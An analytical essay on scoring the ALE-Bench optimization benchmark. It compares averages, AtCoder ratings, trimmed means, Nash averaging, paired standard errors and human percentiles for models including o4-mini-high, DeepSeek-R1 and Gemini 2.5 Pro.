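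One option is to treat the model as if it had entered each contest on the original day. ALE-Bench stores the original date with each problem, and its list of human ratings comes from the end of AHC046, the most recent contest in the set. By then, human results from 2021 had been losing value for about four years. Using the original dates would discount the model's results in the same way and make the comparison with people fairer.

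Reducing performances by age would also make the rating depend on whether the model did well on older or newer problems. If performances lost 100 points a year, a 2400 on ahc001, from March 2021, would count for about 400 points less than a 2400 on ahc046. That difference is reasonable for a person, whose skill may have changed in four years, but the model solved both problems in the same week with the same ability.

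The other option is to give all 40 results the same date. The model's rating would then not depend on the age of the problems, but its performances on old problems would count for more than identical performances by people who competed at the time.

The contest weights also make the rating differ from an average performance, which counts all 40 ALE-Bench problems equally. Four of the problems come from short contests held in 2025 (ahc041, ahc042, ahc044 and ahc046). Under AtCoder's weights, each of these counts half as much as ahc002, a four-hour contest from 2021. AtCoder halved the weight because it was holding more short contests in 2025, which has nothing to do with how informative the problems are about an AI system.

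## What one very high result does to the AHC rating

Suppose an AI system gets a performance of 1200 on each of the 40 problems in ALE-Bench. Its average is 1200, and so is its rating under AtCoder's original formula. Now suppose it comes first on one problem, in the field of 1,000 equal contestants from the earlier example, where first place is worth 2897. Its average rises to 1242, but its rating rises to 1937. A system that performed equally on every problem would need a performance of 1937 on all 40 to get the same rating.

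### How one result fills the top ten places

After the win, the formula's sorted list of performances and stand-ins looks like this:

| Place in the list | Value | Where it comes from | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2897 | the win | 17.3% |
| 2 | 2395 | stand-in for the win | 14.3% |
| 3 | 2101 | stand-in for the win | 11.8% |
| 4 | 1893 | stand-in for the win | 9.8% |
| 5 | 1731 | stand-in for the win | 8.1% |
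| 6 | 1599 | stand-in for the win | 6.7% |
| 7 | 1487 | stand-in for the win | 5.5% |
| 8 | 1390 | stand-in for the win | 4.6% |
| 9 | 1305 | stand-in for the win | 3.8% |
| 10 | 1229 | stand-in for the win | 3.1% |
| 11 to 49 | 1200 each | the other 39 problems | 15.0% |
| 50 onwards | 1160 or less | more stand-ins | under 0.01% |

One problem out of 40 fills the top ten places and gets 85% of the weight. The other 39 share the remaining 15%.

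Most of the increase comes from the stand-ins. Counted only once, at the top of the list, the win would raise the rating by 293 points. The nine stand-ins below it add another 444. In a full record of 40 results, stand-ins raise the rating because they take places that real results would otherwise fill, although they lower a newcomer's rating.

A bad result hardly affects the rating. If the system scores 0 on one problem instead of winning it, its average performance drops by 30 points, but its rating drops by less than a tenth of a point.

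The effect also grows faster than the result that causes it. Here 39 results stay at 1200 and only the last one changes:

| Remaining result | Average | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1170 | 1200 |
| 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 1600 | 1210 | 1269 |
| 2000 | 1220 | 1381 |
| 2400 | 1230 | 1577 |
| 2897 | 1242 | 1937 |

Each extra 400 points on one problem adds 10 points to the average. The rating gains more each time: the first 400 add 69 points, the second 112 and the third 196, because a higher result has more stand-ins above 1200.

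This makes the rating sensitive to the part of the performance scale where one place makes the most difference. Second place in the same field gives a performance of 2651. If the system came second instead of first on its one good problem, its average would fall by 6 points and its rating by 194. On a delivery problem, a slightly shorter route could make that difference.

A second win would add less than the first. With two results of 2897 and 38 of 1200, the rating is 2268, so the second win adds 331 points, compared with 737 for the first.

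### The two results behind a 255-point gap

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the models with average performances of 1220 and 1217, show the same effect in published data. Applied to the results that Imajuku and colleagues list for each problem, the original formula gives DeepSeek-R1 a rating of about 1932 and GPT-4.1 mini about 1708. These are the values at the top of each model's list:

| Place in the list | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
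|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2440 (ahc006) | 2049 (ahc041) |
| 2 | 2348 (ahc035) | 1868 (ahc028) |
| 3 | 1938 (stand-in, ahc006) | 1769 (ahc003) |
| 4 | 1868 (ahc028) | 1769 (ahc034) |
| 5 | 1846 (stand-in, ahc035) | 1723 (ahc004) |
| 6 | 1726 (ahc020) | 1665 (ahc005) |
| 7 | 1658 (ahc039) | 1633 (ahc021) |
| 8 | 1644 (stand-in, ahc006) | 1547 (stand-in, ahc041) |

Five of DeepSeek-R1's top eight values come from two problems, ahc006 and ahc035. If it had merely matched GPT-4.1 mini's 1322 and 1257 on those two, its rating would have been about 1607, 101 points below GPT-4.1 mini's. On the other 38 problems, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 1214 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1158.

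The two high results are quite different. On ahc006, the food-delivery problem, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did very well, with 2472 and 2456. Of the four models, only GPT-4.1 mini did not, so this result reflects GPT-4.1 mini's weakness more than any special strength of DeepSeek-R1.

On one problem, ahc035, DeepSeek-R1 did far better than any other model. The next best got 1638. The task is to breed seeds over several generations so that the final one scores well on several criteria, and it helps to find seeds with the highest possible value on some criterion and preserve those values. DeepSeek-R1's program did roughly that, picking and placing seeds with a simple greedy rule. The idea was good and competently carried out, but Imajuku and colleagues describe the approach as a reasonable baseline that lacked the refinements of higher-ranking humans, such as using simulated annealing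 to decide where to plant each seed.

DeepSeek-R1's failures barely affect its rating. It scored below 800 on five problems, compared with two for GPT-4.1 mini, partly because it often failed to write the required summary of its earlier attempts. Without the summary it couldn't build on them, so it made little progress in its four hours. Raising all five results to 800 would add 27 points to its average but leave its rating, rounded to the nearest point, unchanged. This fault matters to anyone planning to use the model for long tasks, and the average at least reflects it.

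The published ratings, 1891 and 1636, are 41 and 72 points lower than the original formula gives. ALE-Bench uses AtCoder's revised formula, which gives the short 2025 contests half weight. GPT-4.1 mini's best result, on ahc041, comes from one of these contests. If each value from them takes up half a place in the list, GPT-4.1 mini's rating falls by about 39 points, while DeepSeek-R1's hardly changes. That would explain why the published gap is a little wider than 224 points. Time decay may account for most of the remaining drop in each rating.

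### A lower average with a higher rating

DeepSeek-R1 was at least slightly ahead on both scores. In other cases the average and the rating put two models in opposite orders.

Imajuku and colleagues also ran a shorter "one-shot" test, in which a model submits its first working program and gets up to five tries to produce one. Writing in C++, o4-mini-high had the higher average and Gemini 2.5 Pro the higher rating:

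| | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 841 | 832 |
| Rating | 1194 | 1373 |
| Problems at 1600 or above | 0 | 2 |
| Problems at 1200 or above | 3 | 10 |
| Problems at 800 or above | 24 | 24 |
| Problems below 400 | 3 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1200 on ten problems and o4-mini-high on three, so the rating reflects a real difference in how often the two models do well, not just one outlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed badly more often, and these two tendencies nearly cancel out in the average. Someone choosing between the models might reasonably prefer either one.

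The rating is much harder to defend in another comparison from the same test. When the models wrote in Rust, o4-mini-high averaged 882 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 548, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash had the higher rating, 1237 to 1215. Each model reached 1200 on four problems, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 1600, on one of those four. It also fell below 400 on 18 of the 40 problems, while o4-mini-high did so on one. Few people would call Gemini 2.5 Flash the better of the two when it did so badly on almost half the problems.

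### Ten problems instead of 40

The number of problems affects how likely an outlier is. o4-mini-high's rating is 718 points lower on the lite set than on the full set, and the harder lite problems explain only part of the drop.

Under the original formula, o4-mini-high's rating is 2188 on the full set and 1409 on the lite set, a drop of 779 points. The lite set includes none of the six problems on which o4-mini-high exceeded 2000. Its rating on the other 34 problems in the full set would be about 1695, so leaving out those six accounts for 493 of the 779 points.

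Its average on those 34 problems is 1382, slightly below its lite average of 1411. So apart from the missing high results, the lite set was no harder for this model. The rating still drops another 286 points between the 34 problems and the lite set's ten, mainly because fewer results are available to fill the top of the list.

One very high result also raises the rating sharply on a small set. Ten results of 1200 give a rating of 1117. Changing one of them to 2897 raises the rating to 1931, almost the same as with 40 problems. The average rises from 1200 to 1370, which is far less than the rise in the rating but much more than the average rises on the full set, because each result now has a tenth of the weight.

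The lite results include a reversal of this kind. A version of Sakana AI's agent that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro expert advice on common search methods averaged 1264 and had a rating of 1494, while o4-mini-high, refining its programs without that advice, averaged 1411 and had a rating of 1386. The agent's two best results were 2039 and 1830, and o4-mini-high's best was 1686. The agent also fell below 900 on three of the ten problems, while o4-mini-high never fell below 1200.

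Average performance is more consistent between the full and lite sets than one might expect from these ratings. Imajuku and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the two averages across 73 test runs. The averages themselves differ, but systems that do well on one set usually do well on the other.

### Imajuku and colleagues' case against the rating

Imajuku and colleagues prefer the average because a single exceptional performance can inflate the rating and make a system look more capable in general than it is. They also argue that when every system attempts the same problems, the rating adds little information beyond the average.

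The examples above support the warning about inflation. One win can add 737 points, and in the Rust comparison a model with a much lower average received the higher rating.

The claim about insight is harder to accept as it stands. If the rating added almost no information to the average, one high result could not make the two differ so much. Imajuku and colleagues themselves point out that ratings and averages did not always agree in the one-shot test, citing o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the rating puts those models in a different order, it must contain some information about their best results that the average lacks.

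For the twelve models in the main one-shot comparison, the average and the rating agree on which model is better in 56 of the 66 possible pairs. In the longer tests on the full set, which cover seven combinations of model and method, they agree on every pair. So the rating usually adds little for someone who only wants a ranking. But the two scores can give different distances between systems, as they do for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

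The claim also makes more sense if it is about general ability. Once every system has 40 results, anyone interested in the high ones can look at them directly. The rating combines all 40 into one number that is hard to interpret, because 1937 can mean one win and 39 ordinary results or the same good result 40 times.

That is a strong argument against the rating, but it leaves open whether a benchmark should report peaks in some other way.

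### When the best result matters most

An optimization program can be valuable even if the system that wrote it fails at most other tasks. In AHC047, Sakana AI's agent rose from 82nd place to 21st by repeatedly adding better ways for its search to change a solution. A company that needed to solve the AHC047 problem could have used the resulting program straight away, even if the agent had done poorly on other problems.

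This kind of work is also easy to check because a scoring program measures each solution, so it is practical to run several systems and keep the best answer. Running both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini on all 40 problems and keeping the better result each time would have given an average of 1377, about 157 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's alone. (In practice, one would have to choose using the public test cases, which might occasionally favor the wrong program.) For this purpose, the two models' strengths on different problems matter more than their almost identical averages.

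The argument is stronger for someone assessing risks. If a single success at a dangerous task could cause serious harm, failures at 39 other tasks do little to reduce the risk. An average can hide that success almost completely, since even a win adds only 42 points in the example at the start. The full version of Sakana AI's agent averaged 1879 on the lite set, but its individual results ranged from 1189 to 2880. An assessor who saw only the average would not know that the agent could produce a program good enough for fifth place in a real contest.

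However, the AHC rating rewards a system's best results across different problems, and most users can't swap their problem for one that suits the system. If a system handles a factory's scheduling problem badly, for example, its excellent delivery routes don't help the factory. o4-mini-high's six results above 2000 all came from short contests that suited simulated annealing. Sakana AI found that its agent also did well on such problems but struggled in two-week contests and on problems that called for other methods.

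A very high result can also be partly luck. A single run can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 would find its good idea for ahc035 again. If it had scored 1257 on that problem, as GPT-4.1 mini did, its rating under the original formula would have been 121 points lower, while its average would have been 27 points lower.

Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025, updated March 2026) limits the effect of luck within a problem. In its self-refinement setting, Sakana AI took 15 samples and selected the response with the median score on 50 local test cases, so the result reflects a typical attempt. A user with a scoring program would normally keep the best of the 15, and a risk assessor would want to see that result too.

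For either of them, the most useful information is the best performance, the problem it came from, and how often the system can repeat it. DeepSeek-R1's 2348 on ahc035 is much easier to interpret on its own than as part of a rating of 1891.

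## What the average measures and where it misleads

Average performance gives each of the 40 problems in ALE-Bench the same weight. Forty extra points on any problem raise the average by one point, whether the system finished near the top or bottom on it. A system can't skip problems, so every failure counts, and it lowers the average as much as an equally large success raises it.

Unlike AHC ratings, averages can also be broken down by groups of problems and by individual problems. o4-mini-high averaged 1677 on the 23 problems from short contests and 1307 on the 17 from long ones, and weighting these by the number of problems gives its overall average of 1520. The gap between two systems' averages is likewise the average of their gaps on the individual problems, so anyone can check which problems a lead comes from.

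It would still be a mistake to read 1520 as the result that o4-mini-high usually gets.

### The pull of the best results

o4-mini-high's 40 results run from 791 to 2545. The middle two are 1383 and 1402, so its median performance is about 1392, well below its average. It did better than 1520 on only 17 problems.

The six results above 2000 account for most of the difference. Leaving them out lowers the rating by 493 points and the average by 138, so high results raise the average much less than they raise the rating.

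The average can mislead because the performance scale is logarithmic. In a field of 1,000 equal contestants, finishing 1st once and 500th once gives an average of 2048 points, about the same as finishing 22nd twice, although the average of ranks 1 and 500 is about 250.

A last place would exactly cancel out a first place, but o4-mini-high never came close to last, and nothing offset its six high results. Its 1520 is misleading if one thinks a win and a mid-table finish are worse than coming 22nd twice. Someone who needs consistent results would probably think so.

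### Programs that fail

Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to last on ahc020 and ahc012, scoring −70 and 123, with programs that ran slightly over the time limit. Its average is 1352 over all 40 problems and 1422 without those two.

By coincidence, o4-mini-high got two of its best results, 2545 and 2236, on the same two problems. These problems account for 118 of the 168 points between its average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On the other 38 problems, o4-mini-high averaged 1474, only 52 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

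There are good reasons to count such failures. The time limit is part of the problem, and running times always vary a little, so contestants generally leave themselves more time to spare. Imajuku and colleagues left the results unchanged for this reason. A company that replans its deliveries every few minutes would have no use for a program that sometimes misses the deadline.

These failures, however, are weak evidence about the quality of the search. A programmer could fix the fault by changing one number, the time at which the search stops, and in a short contest a person could have submitted the corrected program. If someone will check and repair the code, 1422 may be the better guide to what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do, but for unattended use the better guide is 1352. Publishing the number of failed programs next to the average can help readers interested in either use.

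The size of the penalty for a failure is somewhat arbitrary. The two failures produced performances 193 points apart because a bottom place gives a different performance in different contests. AtCoder's adjustment for values below 400 would have changed them to 124 and 200 and raised the average by 7 points.

Stanford's AIMS lab hosts a version of Imajuku and colleagues' benchmark that records only whether the judge accepted each program. A program is accepted if it produces valid answers within the limits, so on the food-delivery problem any legal route would be accepted, however long. Two of the 102 models, both versions of GPT-5.1, have perfect scores, and 22 others score 95% or higher. o4-mini-high scores 98%, slightly higher than the much newer Claude Fable 5 at 96%.

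Acceptance therefore cannot rank strong models by the quality of their solutions. But it measures how often they fail outright, which the average combines with solution quality. If a system's programs usually score about 1500 and a failed one scores about zero, failing on one problem in 100 lowers the average by about 15 points.

### Medians and trimmed means

Researchers who train programs to play video games have argued about outliers for longer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined benchmarks in which a learning algorithm plays dozens of old Atari games. Its score on each game is scaled so that random play counts as 0 and an average human as 1. Two algorithms scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*. In a set of 55 games, one such score adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as playing every game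 at an average human's level.

A single result on ALE-Bench has a limited effect on the average, because a system that beats everyone gets only the human winner's performance. A rise from 1200 to 3500 on one problem adds only 58 points to the average.

Many Atari researchers switched to the median, but Agarwal and colleagues pointed out that an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. They also found the median unstable. After running five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 games, they concluded that a reliable median takes about 50 to 100 runs, whereas most published results on that benchmark came from three or five.

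They recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. With 40 results, that means averaging the 11th to the 30th. Here are all three measures for the models that Imajuku and colleagues tested for up to four hours per problem:

| Model | Average | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 1520 | 1392 | 1433 |
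| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1352 | about 1370 | about 1350 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1220 | 1198 | 1186 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1217 | 1150 | 1147 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 168 points behind o4-mini-high on the average but only about 80 behind on the interquartile mean, which leaves out both Gemini's failed programs and o4-mini-high's best results. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini are almost level on the average, but DeepSeek-R1 is 40 to 50 points ahead on the other two measures, even though GPT-4.1 mini did better on more of the problems.

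The interquartile mean and the median can both hide complete failure on many problems. If o4-mini-high had scored zero on its ten worst problems, its average would have fallen to 1242, but its interquartile mean would still be 1433. If it had scored zero on its 19 worst, its average would have fallen to 947 and its interquartile mean to 845, but its median would still be 1392.

Agarwal and colleagues pool several runs on every game before trimming, so some of what they discard is unusually good or bad luck. With one run per problem, however, trimming discards half the problems. The organizers of a benchmark presumably included the hard ones to find out whether a system could handle them, so the average is the better main score here. The interquartile mean is still a useful check, because a large difference between the two is a sign that a few results have a big effect on the average.

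Another of their measures, the *optimality gap*, is the average amount by which results fall short of a target. Results above the target earn no extra credit, so the measure limits the effect of outliers only at the top. For a target of 1600, the shortfall is 208 points for o4-mini-high, about 340 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 415 for GPT-4.1 mini and 432 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 mini moves slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek-R1's two very high results no longer make up for its failures. The measure would suit a buyer who needs a good enough program every time and gains little from an excellent one. Its drawback is that somebody has to pick the target.

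### How far to trust a gap between two averages

All of these scores could have come out differently. A model might have had better luck on the day, or AtCoder might have set different problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of uncertainty *prediction noise* and the second *data noise*. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

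o4-mini-high's results have a standard deviation of about 410 points. Dividing by the square root of 40 gives the standard error of the average, about 65 points. If the 40 problems were a random sample of the kind AtCoder sets, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1390 to 1650. Each result comes from a single run, so this range covers both kinds of noise, but nobody can tell from these data how much each contributes.

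Data noise, the error that comes from the choice of problems, usually matters even when every system faces the same fixed set, because a benchmark is usually there to measure an underlying ability. The courier in ahc006 is imaginary, for example, so nobody needs the route itself. People want to know how a system would do on the next problem like it. Wang accepts that data noise is irrelevant when the particular questions are what matters, as in a driving test with published questions or an attempt on a famous open problem.

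Using a fixed set helps with comparisons. A problem that is hard for everyone lowers both systems' averages and has little effect on the gap between them. Wang therefore recommends *paired comparison*, which takes the difference between the two systems on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, an unpaired test can detect a difference between two models that solve about half the tasks only if the gap is at least 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining it with averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

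On ALE-Bench, o4-mini-high did better than GPT-4.1 mini on 32 problems, worse on seven and equally well on one. The average difference is 303 points, with a standard error of 61. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would have given 82. The same calculation for each pair of models gives:

| Pair | Gap between averages | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1 mini | 303 | 61 |
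| o4-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1 | 300 | 69 |
| o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 168 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini | 135 | over 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | 132 | over 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 71 |

A common rule of thumb is to trust a gap of at least two standard errors. Only o4-mini-high's leads over GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1 meet this threshold. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro does not, because the differences between their scores vary so much from problem to problem. For example, o4-mini-high was 2,615 points ahead on ahc020, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's program failed, and 1,655 points behind on ahc009.

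This benchmark has too few problems to detect small gaps between two systems. If their score differences across problems have a standard deviation of 400 points, which is typical here, detecting a true gap of 50 points takes about 250 problems, far more than AtCoder has ever set.

#### What more runs would change

Imajuku and colleagues acknowledge that the problem set is small and that single runs limit their conclusions. They argue, though, that the outcome on each problem should vary little, because a model makes many attempts over several hours and the variation in individual steps evens out. That may be true of a normal run, but it doesn't cover a program that finishes just over the time limit, where a few hundredths of a second can lower the score by more than 1,000 points. The argument also addresses only prediction noise. A model that got the same 40 results every time would still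 have a standard error of 65 points from the choice of problems.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two systems than for measuring one. Suppose a model's result on the same problem typically varied by 200 points from run to run. Four runs per problem instead of one would reduce the standard error of o4-mini-high's average only from 65 to 59, but would reduce the standard error of its lead over GPT-4.1 mini from 61 to 47. The reduction is larger for the lead because pairing has already removed much of the data noise, so prediction noise makes up more of what is left.

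Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging over runs made small differences much easier to detect. But most of those benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, and Wang did not test ALE-Bench, so the 200-point figure is a guess until someone publishes results from repeated runs.

An average also depends on how the benchmark chooses among runs. In the 2025 tests, each model submitted the program with the best public score from its four hours of work, while Sakana AI's 2026 leaderboard uses the median of 15 samples. A gap between an ALE-Bench average from 2025 and one from 2026 can therefore come partly from the change in procedure. The Atari studies had a similar problem, because some researchers reported an algorithm's final scores and others the best scores it reached during training. When Agarwal and colleagues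 used the best scores during training for DER, an older algorithm, it came out far ahead of CURL, a newer one that had seemed better.

### When the set repeats itself

An average that weights every problem equally can still weight skills unequally. If a quarter of the problems call for the same technique, that technique carries a quarter of the weight. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that tasks that look different can test identical skills, and that over-representing a skill biases both averages and Elo ratings.

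Repeating even one problem can reverse the order of two closely matched systems. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4.1 mini by 3 points. If the set contained a second problem with the same results as ahc006, the lead would grow to 30 points. If it instead contained a second problem with the same results as ahc041, GPT-4.1 mini would lead by 18 points.

Other benchmarks contain a lot of repetition. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) found in *Atari-5* that results on five well-chosen Atari games were enough to estimate an algorithm's median score over 57 games to within 10%. ALE-Bench seems less repetitive. The averages on its full and lite versions are closely correlated, but their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is only 0.70, so about 15% of pairs of test runs change order between the two versions. The order changes this much even though the full set includes the lite problems and Imajuku and colleagues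 used the same programs for both.

#### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called *Nash averaging*, which treats evaluation as a game between two players. One chooses a mix of AI systems and tries to get a high score, while the other chooses a mix of problems and tries to keep the score low. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their own mix. Each system's score is its average over the problems, weighted by the equilibrium mix of problems.

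The simplest case has two models and two problems:

| Model | ahc006 | ahc041 | Average | Average with ahc006 counted twice | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2440 | 1203 | 1822 | 2028 | 1736 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1322 | 2049 | 1686 | 1564 | 1736 |

In equilibrium, ahc006 has 43% of the weight and ahc041 has 57%. With any other weights, one of the models would average more than 1736, and the first player would choose that model. A second copy of ahc006 would share the 43% with the original, so both Nash averages would stay the same. Adding redundant or easy problems does no harm, and nobody has to decide which problems are too similar.

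Applied to the performances of o4-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini on all 40 problems, Nash averaging puts 58% of the weight on ahc009, 26% on ahc033, 16% on ahc016 and none on the other 37. All three models get the same Nash average, 953, even though o4-mini-high beat each of the others on at least 30 problems.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticizes Nash averaging because it may judge systems on only a few tasks even when many results are available. The paper adds that a method that ignores copies of a task leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. If half of a company's problems are delivery routes, it may well want half of the test to be about them.

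The tie also casts doubt on one of Balduzzi and colleagues' own results. They applied the method to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games and found that the human tied with the best programs. They took this as a sign that the benchmark has too many games that suit programs, which may be right. But every player with any weight in the equilibrium ties for first place by construction, so the tie alone is weak evidence that the human and the programs are equally good.

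Balduzzi and colleagues concede other limits. The weights depend on which systems are compared, so adding one can change every score, and a small change in the data can change the weights sharply. The method also doesn't let users choose the weights, though they may have good reasons to want different ones.

A more practical check for ALE-Bench is to group similar problems, average performance within each group, and see whether the conclusion depends on how the groups are weighted. For example, giving short and long contests equal weight lowers o4-mini-high's average from 1520 to 1492 but doesn't change the order of the four models.

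## Turning an overall score into a human percentile

In ALE-Bench's 2025 test, o4-mini-high placed in the top 11.8% of humans by rating and the top 22.3% by average performance. To get percentiles like these, one chooses a group of people, calculates the same score for each of them, and finds where the system ranks among them. The choice of group or score can change the percentile even when the system's results stay the same.

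### The people in the comparison

ALE-Bench lists 6,139 active contestants as of the end of AHC046, but it compares AI systems only with the 2,220 who had entered at least five contests. Both percentiles use this smaller group, so a difference in population can't explain the gap between them. Among these 2,220 people, o4-mini-high would rank about 262nd by rating and about 495th by average performance.

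Using the full list would change the rating percentile a lot. Someone with only four contests would need a performance of about 2440 in each to reach o4-mini-high's rating of 2104, so few of the excluded people can be ahead of it. If none were, the model would still rank about 262nd, but out of 6,139 people, which is the top 4.3%.

The contests attract people who enjoy optimization problems, including some who solve them for a living, so neither list is a sample of humans in general, or even of programmers. A high place can mean more when the field is even more selective. Sakana AI mentions that an OpenAI agent came second in AtCoder's 2025 world championship for heuristic contests, where all the human opponents were top players.

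### People's ratings and averages

Imajuku and colleagues argue that ratings overstate the ability of AI systems, and they cite o4-mini-high's lower percentile by average performance as evidence that its results are unusually uneven. But strong human contestants also have ratings well above their averages:

| Rating | People | Contests entered, on average | Average performance | Rating minus average |
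|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500–600 | 52 | 6 | 688 | −138 |
| 1000–1100 | 151 | 9 | 1045 | 5 |
| 1500–1600 | 162 | 16 | 1348 | 202 |
| 2050–2150 | 56 | 27 | 1653 | 447 |
| 2400–2500 | 30 | 28 | 1993 | 457 |

(The last column uses the middle of each rating range.)

o4-mini-high's rating is 584 points above its average. For people with similar ratings, the gap is about 450 points, so only about 135 points are peculiar to the model. Even that isn't extreme. The averages of the 56 people rated 2050 to 2150 have a standard deviation of 135 points. If they follow a bell curve, about nine of the 56 have an average as low as o4-mini-high's.

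The other three models differ more from people with similar ratings:

| Model | Rating | Average performance | Average of people with similar ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2104 | 1520 | 1653 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1636 | 1217 | 1408 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1960 | 1352 | 1578 | 226 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1891 | 1220 | 1550 | 330 |

The warning about ratings therefore applies much more to DeepSeek-R1 than to o4-mini-high, the model that Imajuku and colleagues use as their example.

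The same comparison helps explain the two percentiles. Judging from the percentiles published for other averages, an average of 1653 would be in roughly the top 15%. So a typical person with o4-mini-high's rating would also drop, from the top 11.8% by rating to about the top 15% by average performance. People who rank very high on one measure tend to be less exceptional on another. The rest of the model's drop, from about 15% to 22.3%, comes from its extra 135 points.

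### Which contests people enter, and how many

The people rated 2050 to 2150 had entered an average of 27 contests, while o4-mini-high attempted 40 problems, which gave it more chances at a very high result. If it had attempted only 27 problems drawn at random from the 40, its average would have stayed about the same, but its rating under AtCoder's original formula would typically have been about 120 points lower.

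A drop of that size would take o4-mini-high's published rating to about 1980. People with that rating average about 1600, only 75 to 80 points more than the model. The number of contests therefore accounts for nearly half of the 133-point difference.

People can also raise their averages by choosing contests that suit them. If a person with o4-mini-high's results entered only short contests because they never had two weeks to spare for a long one, their average would be 1677. That is higher than the average of most people with similar ratings, and would put them in roughly the top 14%.

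The human averages are 1252 for short contests, 1257 for long ones and 1260 overall, a small sign that people enter the two formats in different proportions. If everyone had entered them in the same proportion, the overall average could not be higher than both of the others.

Learning has the opposite effect. A person's early results lower their average for years but soon stop affecting their rating, so part of the 450-point human gap comes from improvement over time. o4-mini-high carried nothing over from one problem to the next, so compared with a person of steady skill, its results may be more uneven than the extra 135 points suggest.

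On the ten-problem lite set, the order of the two percentiles reverses. o4-mini-high is in the top 31.2% by average performance but only the top 48.2% by rating, because the stand-ins that lower a newcomer's rating have more effect when there are only ten results. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have a worse percentile by rating. The claim that ratings overstate AI systems is true of the 40-problem set but not of ALE-Bench in general.

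### Different working conditions

A system's percentile also depends on whether it revises its programs. When o4-mini-high submitted its first working C++ program for each problem, its rating was in the top 63.6%. With four hours of revision, its rating was in the top 11.8%.

The "top 11.8%" figure applies to o4-mini-high run with one particular procedure. Imajuku and colleagues also ran the model in OpenHands, a general-purpose framework in which a model can edit files, run programs and browse the web. There it placed in the top 42.2% by rating and the top 81.6% by average performance, apparently because it often stopped long before its time ran out.

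Much of the procedure's strength comes from the number of attempts. For each problem, o4-mini-high wrote 100 or more programs for about $7, and Sakana AI's full agent wrote roughly 1,000 for about $100.

On the lite set, a basic version of the agent, which developed one program at a time, was in the top 56.9% by average performance. Adding expert advice raised it to the top 46.7%, and generating 30 variants at each step raised it to the top 6.8%.

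The systems also have an advantage because they can use algorithms and software that did not exist when people competed, some of them as early as March 2021. AtCoder's judging computers were slightly slower before the summer of 2023, but Imajuku and colleagues re-ran some old solutions on newer computers and found that the solutions' ranks changed little.

The old problems are public, so a model could have been trained on them and on people's solutions. Imajuku and colleagues found no change in any model's results around the date its training data ended. One of them, who helps organize the contests, read all 12 programs that reached a performance of 2000 in the four-hour tests and found that none closely resembled a human submission. This makes copying unlikely, though a model could still have learned useful techniques from discussions published after the contests.

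In other ways the systems were at a disadvantage, with only four hours for the long problems and no live leaderboard. ALE-Bench can't reproduce the leaderboard because AtCoder keeps the record of score changes during a contest confidential.

### ALE-Agent's live contests

A live contest removes several of these differences. Everyone sees the problem for the first time, with the same deadline and the same leaderboard, although an AI system can still write far more programs. Sakana AI has entered its agent, ALE-Agent, in AtCoder's contests with the company's permission. Three of its results are:

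| Contest | Place | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| AHC046 | 154th | top 16% |
| AHC047, 18 May 2025 | 21st | top 2% |
| AHC058, 14 December 2025 | 1st of 805 | top 0.1% |

The agent changed between contests, so these results measure different versions of it. In AHC046 it was still in development and searched through many programs without the expert advice that Sakana AI later described. In AHC058 it used two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and called them 4,773 times during the four-hour contest. The run cost about $1,300.

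AHC046 is also one of the problems in ALE-Bench, where the full agent had a performance of 2153, compared with 1915 in the live contest. The two versions of the agent differed and each ran once, so the 238-point gap could come from the expert advice, luck or both. The benchmark's scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. When Imajuku and colleagues submitted the agent's ahc039 program to AtCoder's judge, its score corresponded to fifth place, as ALE-Bench had calculated.

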